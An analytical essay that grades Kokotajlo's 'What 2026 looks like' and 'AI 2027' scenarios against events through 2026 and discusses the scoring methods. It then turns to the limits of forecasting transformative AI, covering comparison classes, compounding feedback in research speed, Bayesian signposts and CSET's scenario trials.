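It is hard to find out whether a scenario changed a policy, but once the years it covers have passed, anyone can compare its events with what happened. This is now possible for two of Kokotajlo's stories. *What 2026 looks like*, from August 2021, runs year by year to 2026, and *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes 2025 and 2026 before it reaches superintelligence. Both got a good deal right, though how much depends on the grading rules.

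### Turning a story into claims

Anyone grading a scenario first has to decide which sentences count as claims. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (Spicer, 2025) grades 35 claims from the 2021 story's account of 2022 to 2024. Some are nearly measurable, such as the claim that the largest models of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Others are vague, such as "The hype is building." Spicer also had a language model search the text for claims. It overlooked several passages but found two claims he had missed, so two graders may well start from different lists.

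Graders may also disagree about what a claim means. The story mentions in passing that political campaigns use AI to influence voters in 2024 "in the lead-up to Harris' election". Kamala Harris ran for president that year, which nobody could have been sure of in 2021, but she lost. One grader could mark this claim wrong and another could mark it half right.

Some claims are also much easier to get right than others. In the story's account of 2023, self-driving cars are not about to arrive, which many people would have predicted anyway. To allow for this, Spicer borrowed a scoring system from a report by the research group Arb on the track records of famous futurists. Each claim gets 0 points if it is wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if right. The grader multiplies these points by a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

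The product gives higher scores for insight but hardly penalizes mistakes. Someone who makes ten claims of difficulty 5 and gets three right averages 3 points, while someone who makes ten claims of difficulty 1 and gets them all right averages 2. The first person may be more interesting to read, but seven of their ten claims are wrong.

Kokotajlo proposed a different standard in 2021. He expected events to diverge from his story quickly, and challenged anyone who later criticized him for this to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair way to compare scenario writers, but hardly anyone wrote such a scenario, so a story could meet the standard without being very accurate.

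People grading a prediction in hindsight may be tempted to stretch it to fit events. In the 2021 story, Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system. In a 2025 reply to Spicer, Kokotajlo admitted that this "totally didn't happen", but added, half joking, that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social, so perhaps things were on track. By 2026 he counted the prediction as a failure. Graders can guard against stretching a prediction by writing down what would count as success before looking at the news.

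The choice of which scenario to grade matters even more. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of the 2021 story that "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. People discuss this story because it turned out to be largely accurate. Suppose 30 people each write a scenario, and each has an independent 10% chance of being this accurate by luck. There is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, and people will read that one five years later.

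Failed predictions are easy to find. *2025 in AI predictions* grades various people's predictions for that year. Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another person gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics. The first prediction was mostly false and the second was false. Both people expected fast progress, as Kokotajlo did, so that expectation alone did not make a forecaster accurate.

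### *What 2026 looks like*, claim by claim

Spicer found that more than half of the claims were completely right.

| Verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(Spicer's printed totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong claims contain an addition error.) The share of correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Kokotajlo had built each year on the one before, so an early mistake could make later claims wrong, and he was also predicting further ahead for the later years.

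Spicer graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The evaluation is therefore less independent than it looks, though Lifland did not review every claim. Kokotajlo himself gives the fullest account for 2025 and 2026, in his interview with Collier. The table below draws on both reviews and on the 2021 text.

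| Claim and its year in the story | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People pay for chatbots built from language models (2022) | OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 | Right |
| The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year (2023) | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached about $2 billion a year | Roughly right |
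| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | American controls began in late 2022 | Right, but it happened earlier |
| New factories start to relieve the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage grew worse | Wrong |
| Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly (2024) | Neither happened | Wrong |
| AI propaganda shapes much of American political discussion (2024) | Some appeared, but apparently much less | Probably wrong |
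| Developers have AI work for longer before it answers, instead of making models bigger (2025) | This became a main route to better models | Right |
| AI assistants do useful economic work (2026) | They do | Right, by another route |
| The internet splits into ideological territories with separate software (2026) | It did not | Wrong |
| AI has not sped up world economic growth (2026) | No large effect has appeared | Right |

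Even the successes involve some judgement. The story says "hundreds of millions of dollars", but Collier accepted anything above $100 million. The story also says that nobody trains a substantially bigger model in 2024. Spicer listed this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year. They disagree about what counts as "substantially" bigger, which the story does not define.

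The prediction about chips failed for a more definite reason. Kokotajlo expected the industry to build many new factories by 2024. Spicer found that seven had opened since 2022, of which only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long physical projects take. Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected building to go faster than it did, but he rejected the broader claim. His story had no self-driving cars or economic boom, and it had hundreds of millions of people using chatbots in 2026, while he now expects billions. One bad forecast about factories cannot show whether Collier is right, but it matters for *AI 2027*, in which robots build factories very quickly.

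Kokotajlo says he "basically missed" on propaganda. He had feared that governments and parties would train AI to change people's opinions, using polls to measure what worked. He is still very uncertain, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, and he says the effect could be negligible or as large as in his story. Collier doubts that AI can easily change people's core political beliefs. The prediction about separate internets is easier to judge. It depended on technology companies continuing to moderate their platforms in ways the political right resented, but several changed course.

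Spicer had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. The table fits this, apart from the chip factories, and political developments are harder to extrapolate than the cost of training. The errors went in both directions, as Kokotajlo overestimated propaganda but, in Spicer's view, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

### Agents that did not come from games

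The story's most striking success is its prediction of the assistants of 2026, but Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would build them. In his story, researchers train language models on games, beginning with Diplomacy, in which players form and betray alliances. The games give the models practice at pursuing a goal over many steps, and a year later developers use the same method to build assistants. Real developers trained their models mainly on mathematics, programming and web research.

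The story got the outcome right and the year nearly right, so this error in one of its causal links makes no difference to a forecaster who only has to say whether assistants will be useful in 2026. It matters more to someone who uses the story to decide what to watch for. A reader in 2021 might have waited for an AI that plays Diplomacy like an expert and expected good assistants about a year later. The program Cicero reached roughly that level in 2022 (though according to Kokotajlo only when its opponents did not know it was an AI), so the reader would have expected the assistants in 2023, about three years too early.

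The story also stops before its most important event, an AI takeover. Kokotajlo later commented that he had drafted this part as a chapter for 2027, but found it difficult to write and published the earlier years without it. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to take 20 years or more had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. Its good record therefore covers only the years before the takeover, and nobody can yet say whether the same reasoning works for what he thought would come next.

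### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their newer story with events up to the end of 2025. They graded 15 quantitative predictions by estimating the pace of real progress relative to the story. A pace of 1 means progress matches the story, and 2 means it is twice as fast. If a company's revenue doubles in six months in the story but takes a year in reality, the pace is 0.5.

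The results varied widely:

- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored this at 44% of the predicted pace.
- Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although they doubted that any company had completed a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.
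- On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs real software, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score they counted was 74.5%.

Their overall figure was 65%. They combined the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then combined the categories. Depending on the exact method, this gave between 58% and 66%, so the figure they chose is near the top of the range. When they weighted every prediction equally instead, the average was 75% and the median was 84%.

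The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If all seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 0.5, the average of the 15 predictions would be 0.73, but the average of the five categories would be 0.6. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they were more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be. This is a good reason, and the higher figure would have made their predictions look more accurate.

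The AI Futures Project has since revised the grade upwards. A note added to the post says that, as of July 2026, preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. This estimate is separate from the 75% average from February. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%. The project had posted no later grade by 24 November 2026.

### From a pace to a date

A pace can be converted into a date by stretching the story's calendar. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over all programming and then becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, when the story appeared, and December 2027 is 32 months after it. At 65% of the pace, the waits become

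21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

The rapid advance would then run from December 2027 to May 2029, which Lifland and Kokotajlo describe as "late-2027 to mid-2029". The same arithmetic gives the dates for their later estimates.

| Pace relative to the story | The advance begins | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
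| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

Revising the pace from 65% to 75% moves the last date forward by six months. The estimate depends so much on how the predictions are combined that these dates are not precise to the month.

The calculation also assumes that the pace of events stays the same throughout the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, and after adjusting for this they got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. They did not simply adopt this range as their forecast. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount, partly because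 the grading of *AI 2027* suggested that it was close to being on track.

A larger difficulty is that the scenario's research process changes in 2027, from people doing most of the work with AI's help to AI doing it, with each improvement speeding up the next. A reader of the blog Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, and that success in the first is little evidence for the second. The blog itself argues that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a slower, messier process make similar predictions until AI becomes far more capable. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, though people will have to interpret it carefully. Even so, comparing the years before the change with events should not be expected to settle which view is right.

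### The measure that matters most

Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up its own development, best connects the two halves of the story. If AI lets a company make two years' worth of improvements to its methods in one year, the uplift is 2. In the story, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift scored only 17%, far below the overall score of 65%, and argued that it was the most important part of the forecast.

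Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the score looked worse than it was. They had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Then METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when allowed to use AI. The forecasting team lowered its estimate for early 2025 but kept the original figure as the baseline for grading.

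Suppose, using invented figures, that uplift in the story rises from 1.2 to 1.4 during 2025. The team later decides that the true figure was 1.0 at the start of the year and 1.2 at the end. Uplift rose by 0.2, as predicted, but a grader who keeps the original baseline of 1.2 will record no progress.

Their explanation is reasonable, but the error still matters. If AI was giving less help at the start of the year than they thought, it also has further to go before it can do the research itself. Uplift is the most important number for the second half of the story, but it is hard to measure and has the weakest evidence. Programmers often report large gains, and Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of 2 for their own programming, but METR's trial is a reason to distrust such impressions.

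### Grading one's own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose which sentences to grade, what evidence to use and how to combine the scores. They published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions that anyone can check, but their verdicts on the rest of the story are harder to check. They judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, including AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They also admitted mistakes. For example, the story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they estimated the real lead at two months at most. They also noted that some of the accurate passages were already true when they published the story.

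Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project post found some of the grading too generous. One objected that "frequently", the story's word for how often companies update their models, had never been defined. Another disputed the verdict that AI's ability to help build biological weapons was on track. The evidence was that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safeguards, but according to this reader, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing them.

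Outsiders sometimes grade a scenario more generously than its own authors do. *Checking in on AI-2027* called the SWE-bench prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% in September 2025. It also listed Opus 4.1 at 80% in August, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo listed it at 74.5%, which made their own prediction look less accurate. Published scores depend on how many attempts a model gets and what tools it can use, which may explain the gap.

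### titotal's criticism of the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with a statistical model of when AI would be able to program as well as the best people. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long criticism of it. Part of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon. An AI's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes four times out of five. The horizon had been doubling at a fairly steady rate. In one version of the model, to which the team gave substantial weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

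T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. titotal objected that the measurements did not justify this curve, and that it made the forecast depend surprisingly little on how capable AI is today. If a milestone is ten doublings away, reaching it takes 50 months at a steady five months per doubling, and about 33 on the accelerating curve. If today's AI is a thousand times worse than we thought, the milestone is 20 doublings away, and reaching it takes 100 months on the steady curve but only about 44 on the accelerating one.

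Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended its assumption of accelerating growth. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would in effect be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is possible. This is a good argument for eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

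titotal also objected that a graph the team had shared did not show what its model predicted. The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged an error in the graph, and the error affects the grade. METR's measurements up to the end of 2025 had advanced at 66% of the pace of the published curve, but at 104% of the pace of a curve that correctly represents the April 2025 model. The same measurements show the story running late or slightly early, depending on which curve counts as the prediction. The team replaced the model in December 2025 and estimates that the new one would have given a pace somewhere in between. In August 2026 it changed that model too, to allow for the time it takes to train an AI before an improvement in software has any effect. This makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

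Since the story's date did not come from the model, titotal's criticism removes some of the plot's support but does not refute it. A model with many careful inputs can still depend on one or two guesses, as an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra also shows. Kokotajlo had used her figures for computing costs in 2021. According to Alexander's review of the forecast, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and what computing power would cost. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, and this was enough to throw off her estimate of when advanced AI would arrive.

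### What forecasters expected over the same period

A pace of 65 or 75% looks better when compared with other people's forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about AI. Todd, who had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, joined the panel in August 2025.

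| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
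| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's, so the panel did worse than these rows suggest. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he considered. Overall, it predicted faster progress than occurred, but it underestimated revenue.

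Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

But these five misses share one cause, so they are closer to one mistake than to five. Todd explains that AI had been improving faster since 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He put many of his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so anyone who had hedged was too low on several questions at once. If progress had slowed down instead, *AI 2027* would have looked reckless compared with the same superforecasters.

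Forecasters also overestimated some progress. In a survey about 2025, the typical respondent predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench by the end of the year; the actual score was 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, which made their forecasts more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

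The comparison also involves different kinds of forecast. *AI 2027* described the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later, so they should have expected reality to lag behind the story. The panel gave medians, which events should exceed about half the time. Forecasts with stated probabilities are also easier to judge afterwards than a sentence like "The hype is building". *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions about what AI would be able to do that year. One concerned playing Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. A version of Claude finished one of the Pokémon games in May and another version did so much faster in June, and the forecaster recorded a miss.

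### How much two good scenarios prove

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his success with the 2021 story should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead, which should make it easier to get right. But it predicts more technical changes, including AI that learns continuously and AI that takes over research, and none of these had happened when he wrote it.

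Some invented numbers can make his answer more precise. Suppose a reader initially gives a 20% chance that Kokotajlo is an unusually good forecaster of AI. Also suppose such a forecaster would write something as accurate as the 2021 story 40% of the time, and anyone else 10% of the time. After seeing how accurate the story was, the reader should raise the 20% to 50%. This assumes she picked him out in advance. If she heard of him only because his story turned out best among 30, the increase should be much smaller, since one of the 30 would probably have done that well anyway.

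*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, do not have this problem, because both were famous before anyone could grade them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important. *Situational Awareness* brings the number of well-known texts to three, but the same person led two of them, and all three deal with a period in which AI improved quickly.

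These cases are too few to show that writing scenarios makes people better at forecasting, or that detailed stories are more accurate than panels' forecasts. But they justify taking Kokotajlo's expectations about the next year or two of AI capabilities more seriously than those of someone with no record. He has no record yet on what AI does once it runs its own research. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that the evidence available at the end of 2026 will be enough to tell with much confidence whether the takeoff will begin in 2027.

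## What limits follow for forecasting transformative AI

Kokotajlo's forecasting record comes from years when people did most AI research and nearly all other work. Transformative AI would change that, and earlier evidence may be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

### What present uses hold constant

When the benefits agency measures how often its officials correct the drafting program, it relies on officials who know how to decide a claim and on rules that parliament wrote. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems decide the claims, represent the claimants and draft the benefit laws. Nobody would be left who could make the corrections, so the agency could not measure an equivalent error rate.

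Any measurement of a present use depends on who currently does the work and sets the rules. Transformative AI would probably change both, so even a careful measurement is weak evidence about what would happen afterward.

This is a good reason not to carry over an entire figure, but parts of it may still apply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that began with a 2023 summit of governments, describes how slowly hospitals adopt AI. Systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Better AI might shorten the paperwork and the training, but it can't make patients in a trial recover or relapse sooner. A forecaster who splits the delay into its causes can therefore keep some of it in a forecast for 2040.

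Adoption figures need the same treatment. According to *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a study by the British Government Office for Science, about a quarter of British firms use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. These figures show that useful software takes time to spread, but they describe firms deciding whether to give a program to their staff. A firm made up mostly of AI systems would never face that decision, and it might take customers from firms that were still deciding.

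### Trends in computing and guesses about politics

Technical forecasters can extend a series of past measurements. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. They give two figures for its possible growth by 2030, 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. Fivefold annual growth produces the first figure in three years and the second in five, so the discrepancy probably comes from counting different numbers of years. A reader can work this out because the growth has been measured, but nobody has a comparable series for how parliaments react when an AI system causes a disaster.

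Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, posted on 1 December, concludes that the people who have forecast AI well are losing their advantage. "Alpha" is an investor's word for doing better than the market. These forecasters had it, Nardo thinks, because they took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. The argument runs as follows:

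1. Their record is much better on technology than on politics and culture. Besides the misses in Kokotajlo's 2021 story, Nardo cites *AI 2027*, in which China centralises its AI companies and their computing power by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in fact still compete independently.
2. Politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Nardo asks, for example, who shapes Donald Trump's views on AI, whom voters will blame for lost jobs, and whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. Extending a graph answers none of these questions.
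3. Forecasts are already getting less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story alone and described one course of events five years ahead. *AI 2027* took a team much longer and looked about two years ahead, yet it came with wide ranges of dates and two endings.

The claim about precision is the weakest. The 2021 story looks precise because Kokotajlo published one future and left out most of his uncertainty. It also stopped before the AI takeover, whereas *AI 2027* goes on to superintelligence. Covering a harder subject and stating uncertainty more openly would widen the ranges even if politics mattered no more than before.

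Nardo's division between technology and everything else is also too simple. In 2021 Kokotajlo was right about American chip controls but wrong about chip factories. *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's revenue, an economic figure, but one with past data that a forecaster can extrapolate. The availability of such data may matter more than whether the subject is technical.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, reports that Tetlock's best political forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. Good forecasters look up how often similar events have happened, adjust for the case at hand, and revise as news arrives. But when they look three to five years ahead, even the best do little better than random guessing. They could usefully estimate how likely the US and China are to sign an agreement on AI next year, but they could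 say little about who will control AI in 2032.

Superforecasters, who have this political skill, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. So far, different people have shown skill at forecasting politics and at forecasting AI capabilities, but a forecast of transformative AI requires both. Nardo is right that success at forecasting capabilities is weak evidence that someone can forecast politics, and the reverse is also true.

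How much the politics will matter depends partly on a technical question, how fast AI progresses. If AI took over AI research and became superintelligent within six months, most parliaments could not pass a law in time, but if this took ten years, the answers to Nardo's questions might decide the outcome.

### Which past to compare it with

A forecaster who estimates the chance of transformative AI from similar past events must first decide which events are similar. The choice of this group, called a comparison class, nearly determines the answer, so two forecasters can both count correctly and reach very different estimates. Someone who counts changes as large as the Industrial Revolution might find two in the last 10,000 years, the other being the start of farming, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 5,000 for any given year. Someone who counts the tests on which AI has overtaken people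 will find many in the last ten years alone and expect more soon.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), gives each of its four scenarios a different precedent.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
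| Progress slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks | Antibiotics, with many discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and fewer afterwards |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

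All four histories began with a steep rise. An engineer who extended the curve for aircraft in 1955 would have been badly wrong, but the same method would have worked for chips in 1975. Hobbs and colleagues could match precedents to scenarios because they knew how each history had ended. The precedents therefore show that all four shapes occur, but not which one AI is following.

Comparisons are more informative when the forecaster asks why progress slowed. The discovery of antibiotics slowed because researchers had exhausted what their methods could easily find. Someone who expects AI to slow for a similar reason should say what is running out. One candidate is high-quality text, since developers already train models on nearly as much of it as the public internet contains. Others can then check whether pictures, video or AI-written text make up for the shortage.

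Checking causes in this way narrows the dispute but does not end it. AI already helps programmers build the next AI, whereas faster aircraft did not design their successors. People who think this feedback will become strong reject most precedents, while others expect it to stay weak and see AI as one more invention.

### How a small error grows

If AI speeds up AI research, a small mistake about the present can become a large mistake about the future. Take an invented case in which research at its original speed raises its own speed by 30% in a year, and research at twice that speed raises it by 60%. If s is the speed at the start of a year, the speed a year later is

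s × (1 + 0.3 × s)

A forecaster believes that AI isn't helping yet and starts from a speed of 1. In truth, AI already makes research 10% faster.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in the forecast | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.81 | 2.79 | 5.12 | 12.97 |
| True speed | 1.10 | 1.46 | 2.11 | 3.43 | 6.97 | 21.56 |
| True speed exceeds the forecast by | 10% | 13% | 16% | 23% | 36% | 66% |

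With steady growth of 30% a year and no feedback, the two speeds after five years would be about 3.7 and 4.1, still only 10% apart. A 10% error is optimistic, because experts' estimates of how much AI helps programmers have ranged from a small loss of speed to a doubling.

However, the error grows like this only while nothing interrupts the feedback. Suppose a shortage of computers for experiments limits research to three times its original speed. The true speed reaches that limit in the third year and the forecast speed reaches it in the fourth, so they agree from then on. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strong the feedback is and what could stop it. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on both as minimal. On one test of research engineering, AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour ones.

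A pilot study that they cite shows how unsure forecasters are. It asked for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, since 18% would be a fall for the experts. A single forecaster who gave both the 8% and the 18% could not consistently give the condition more than about a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% is already about 8%. Group medians need not obey this limit exactly, but individual forecasters can use it to check their conditional forecasts.

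### From a story to a probability

A forecaster who must estimate the chance of "transformative AI by 2035" has little to hold on to. A scenario can break the question into parts, as in this invented story:

> In 2027 an AI company lets its systems run month-long research projects without supervision. Most of the projects succeed, and the company stops hiring junior researchers. New models appear every three months. By the end of 2030 the systems do all of the company's research, and people only choose the goals.

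A forecaster could estimate parts of the story, such as the length of the projects and the time between models. The story also makes one event depend on another, since the company stops hiring only after the projects succeed. It raises questions that forecasters will be able to answer well before 2030.

Such a story might bring together the two camps that Tetlock and Scoblic describe in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), planners who judge plausibility and forecasters who calculate odds. In their 2020 article, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario, so that the answers indicate which future is approaching. Each question must be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI transform research?" fails this test. The questions should also be varied, so that one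 misleading event doesn't determine the conclusion.

Here is how the method could work for the story, again with invented numbers.

1. A forecaster states the outcome so that it includes every route to it: by the end of 2030, AI does nearly all the research at one or more leading AI companies. She gives this outcome, H, a 25% chance.
2. She chooses a signpost, S, an observable event that would favour H. By the end of 2027, an independent organisation reports that an AI system completed at least half of a set of month-long research projects without help.
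3. She makes two conditional forecasts. If H is going to happen, S has a 70% chance of appearing in time. If it isn't, S has a 20% chance.
4. When the result is known, she applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

P(H given S) = P(S given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(S given H) × P(H) + P(S given not H) × P(not H)]

= 0.7 × 0.25 ÷ (0.7 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.54

If the signpost appears, her probability rises from 25% to 54%. If the deadline passes without it, her probability falls to 11%. She can also revise before either happens, which Scoblic and Tetlock consider the main advantage of the method. Her figures imply a 32.5% chance that the signpost will appear. If a good panel of forecasters later puts that chance at 60%, her probability of H becomes 0.6 × 54% + 0.4 × 11%, or about 37%.

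A second signpost needs more care. Suppose the company does stop hiring junior researchers, which she had considered three times as likely if H is coming as if it isn't. Treating this as separate evidence would raise her probability of H from 54% to 78%. But in the story the company stops hiring because the projects succeed. Given that success, she might put the probability of a hiring stop at 80% if H is coming and 60% if it isn't, which would raise her probability of H only to 61%. Someone who had not read the story might well have counted the same evidence twice.

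### What happened when CSET tried it

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tested a simplified version of the proposal on Foretell, its forecasting platform. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) sets out three scenarios for 2025. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tension between the United States and China rises and the AI industry booms. In "Domestic & Securitized", tension rises and the industry declines. In "Virtually Integrated", tension falls and the industry booms. CSET left out a fourth scenario, in which tension falls and the industry declines, because it considered this unlikely.

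The team listed the trends that would lead to each scenario and chose measurable stand-ins for them, such as the value of trade for tension with China. Foretell's members, about 1,000 people and mostly graduate students, forecast the figures. The team then calculated how surprising each forecast was:

trend departure = (crowd's forecast − projection from past data) ÷ width of the projection's confidence interval

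The crowd expected American trade with China to total $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width of $156 billion gives a departure from trend of 0.9, in the direction of more tension. Four such measures of tension averaged 0.6. Page and colleagues' preliminary finding was that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely.

Averaging the crowd's numbers for each scenario would have reversed part of this result. The crowd also expected a boom in remote programming jobs, presumably because of the pandemic. That trend's departure of 5.2 was by far the largest, and it favoured "Virtually Integrated". A plain average of each scenario's trends gives "Virtually Integrated" about 0.9, "Tense Economic-Security Balance" 0.3 and "Domestic & Securitized" minus 0.9. Page and colleagues chose not to average the trends because, with so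 few measures, doing so would magnify any error in choosing and weighting them. That was sensible, but it means the team ranked the scenarios by its own judgement instead of deriving the ranking from the crowd's numbers.

In March 2021 CSET announced that, in early results, the crowd was outperforming projections from past data. This supports the crowd's forecasts of trade and jobs, but testing whether a scenario can be inferred from those forecasts would require many scenarios whose outcomes are known.

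In a second trial, CSET asked 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley. Some expected it to improve and others did not. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three figures: Americans' confidence in the military, the revenue of large technology companies, and the value of those companies' defence contracts. On all three, a crowd of nearly 400 forecasters agreed more with the group that expected no improvement. The sample of 17 was small, but the trial turned a vague disagreement into specific questions whose answers could be checked.

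It also found a disagreement that is harder for a crowd to settle. Nearly half of the first group believed that a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship, and nobody in the second group did. The two groups would therefore draw different conclusions from the same revenue figures. The same can happen with the month-long research projects. A sceptic might think that AI could well pass that test without coming close to replacing researchers, and so put the probability of the signpost if H is false at 50% instead of 20%. The same success would raise her probability of H only from 25% to 32%.

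### Choosing when the probabilities are missing

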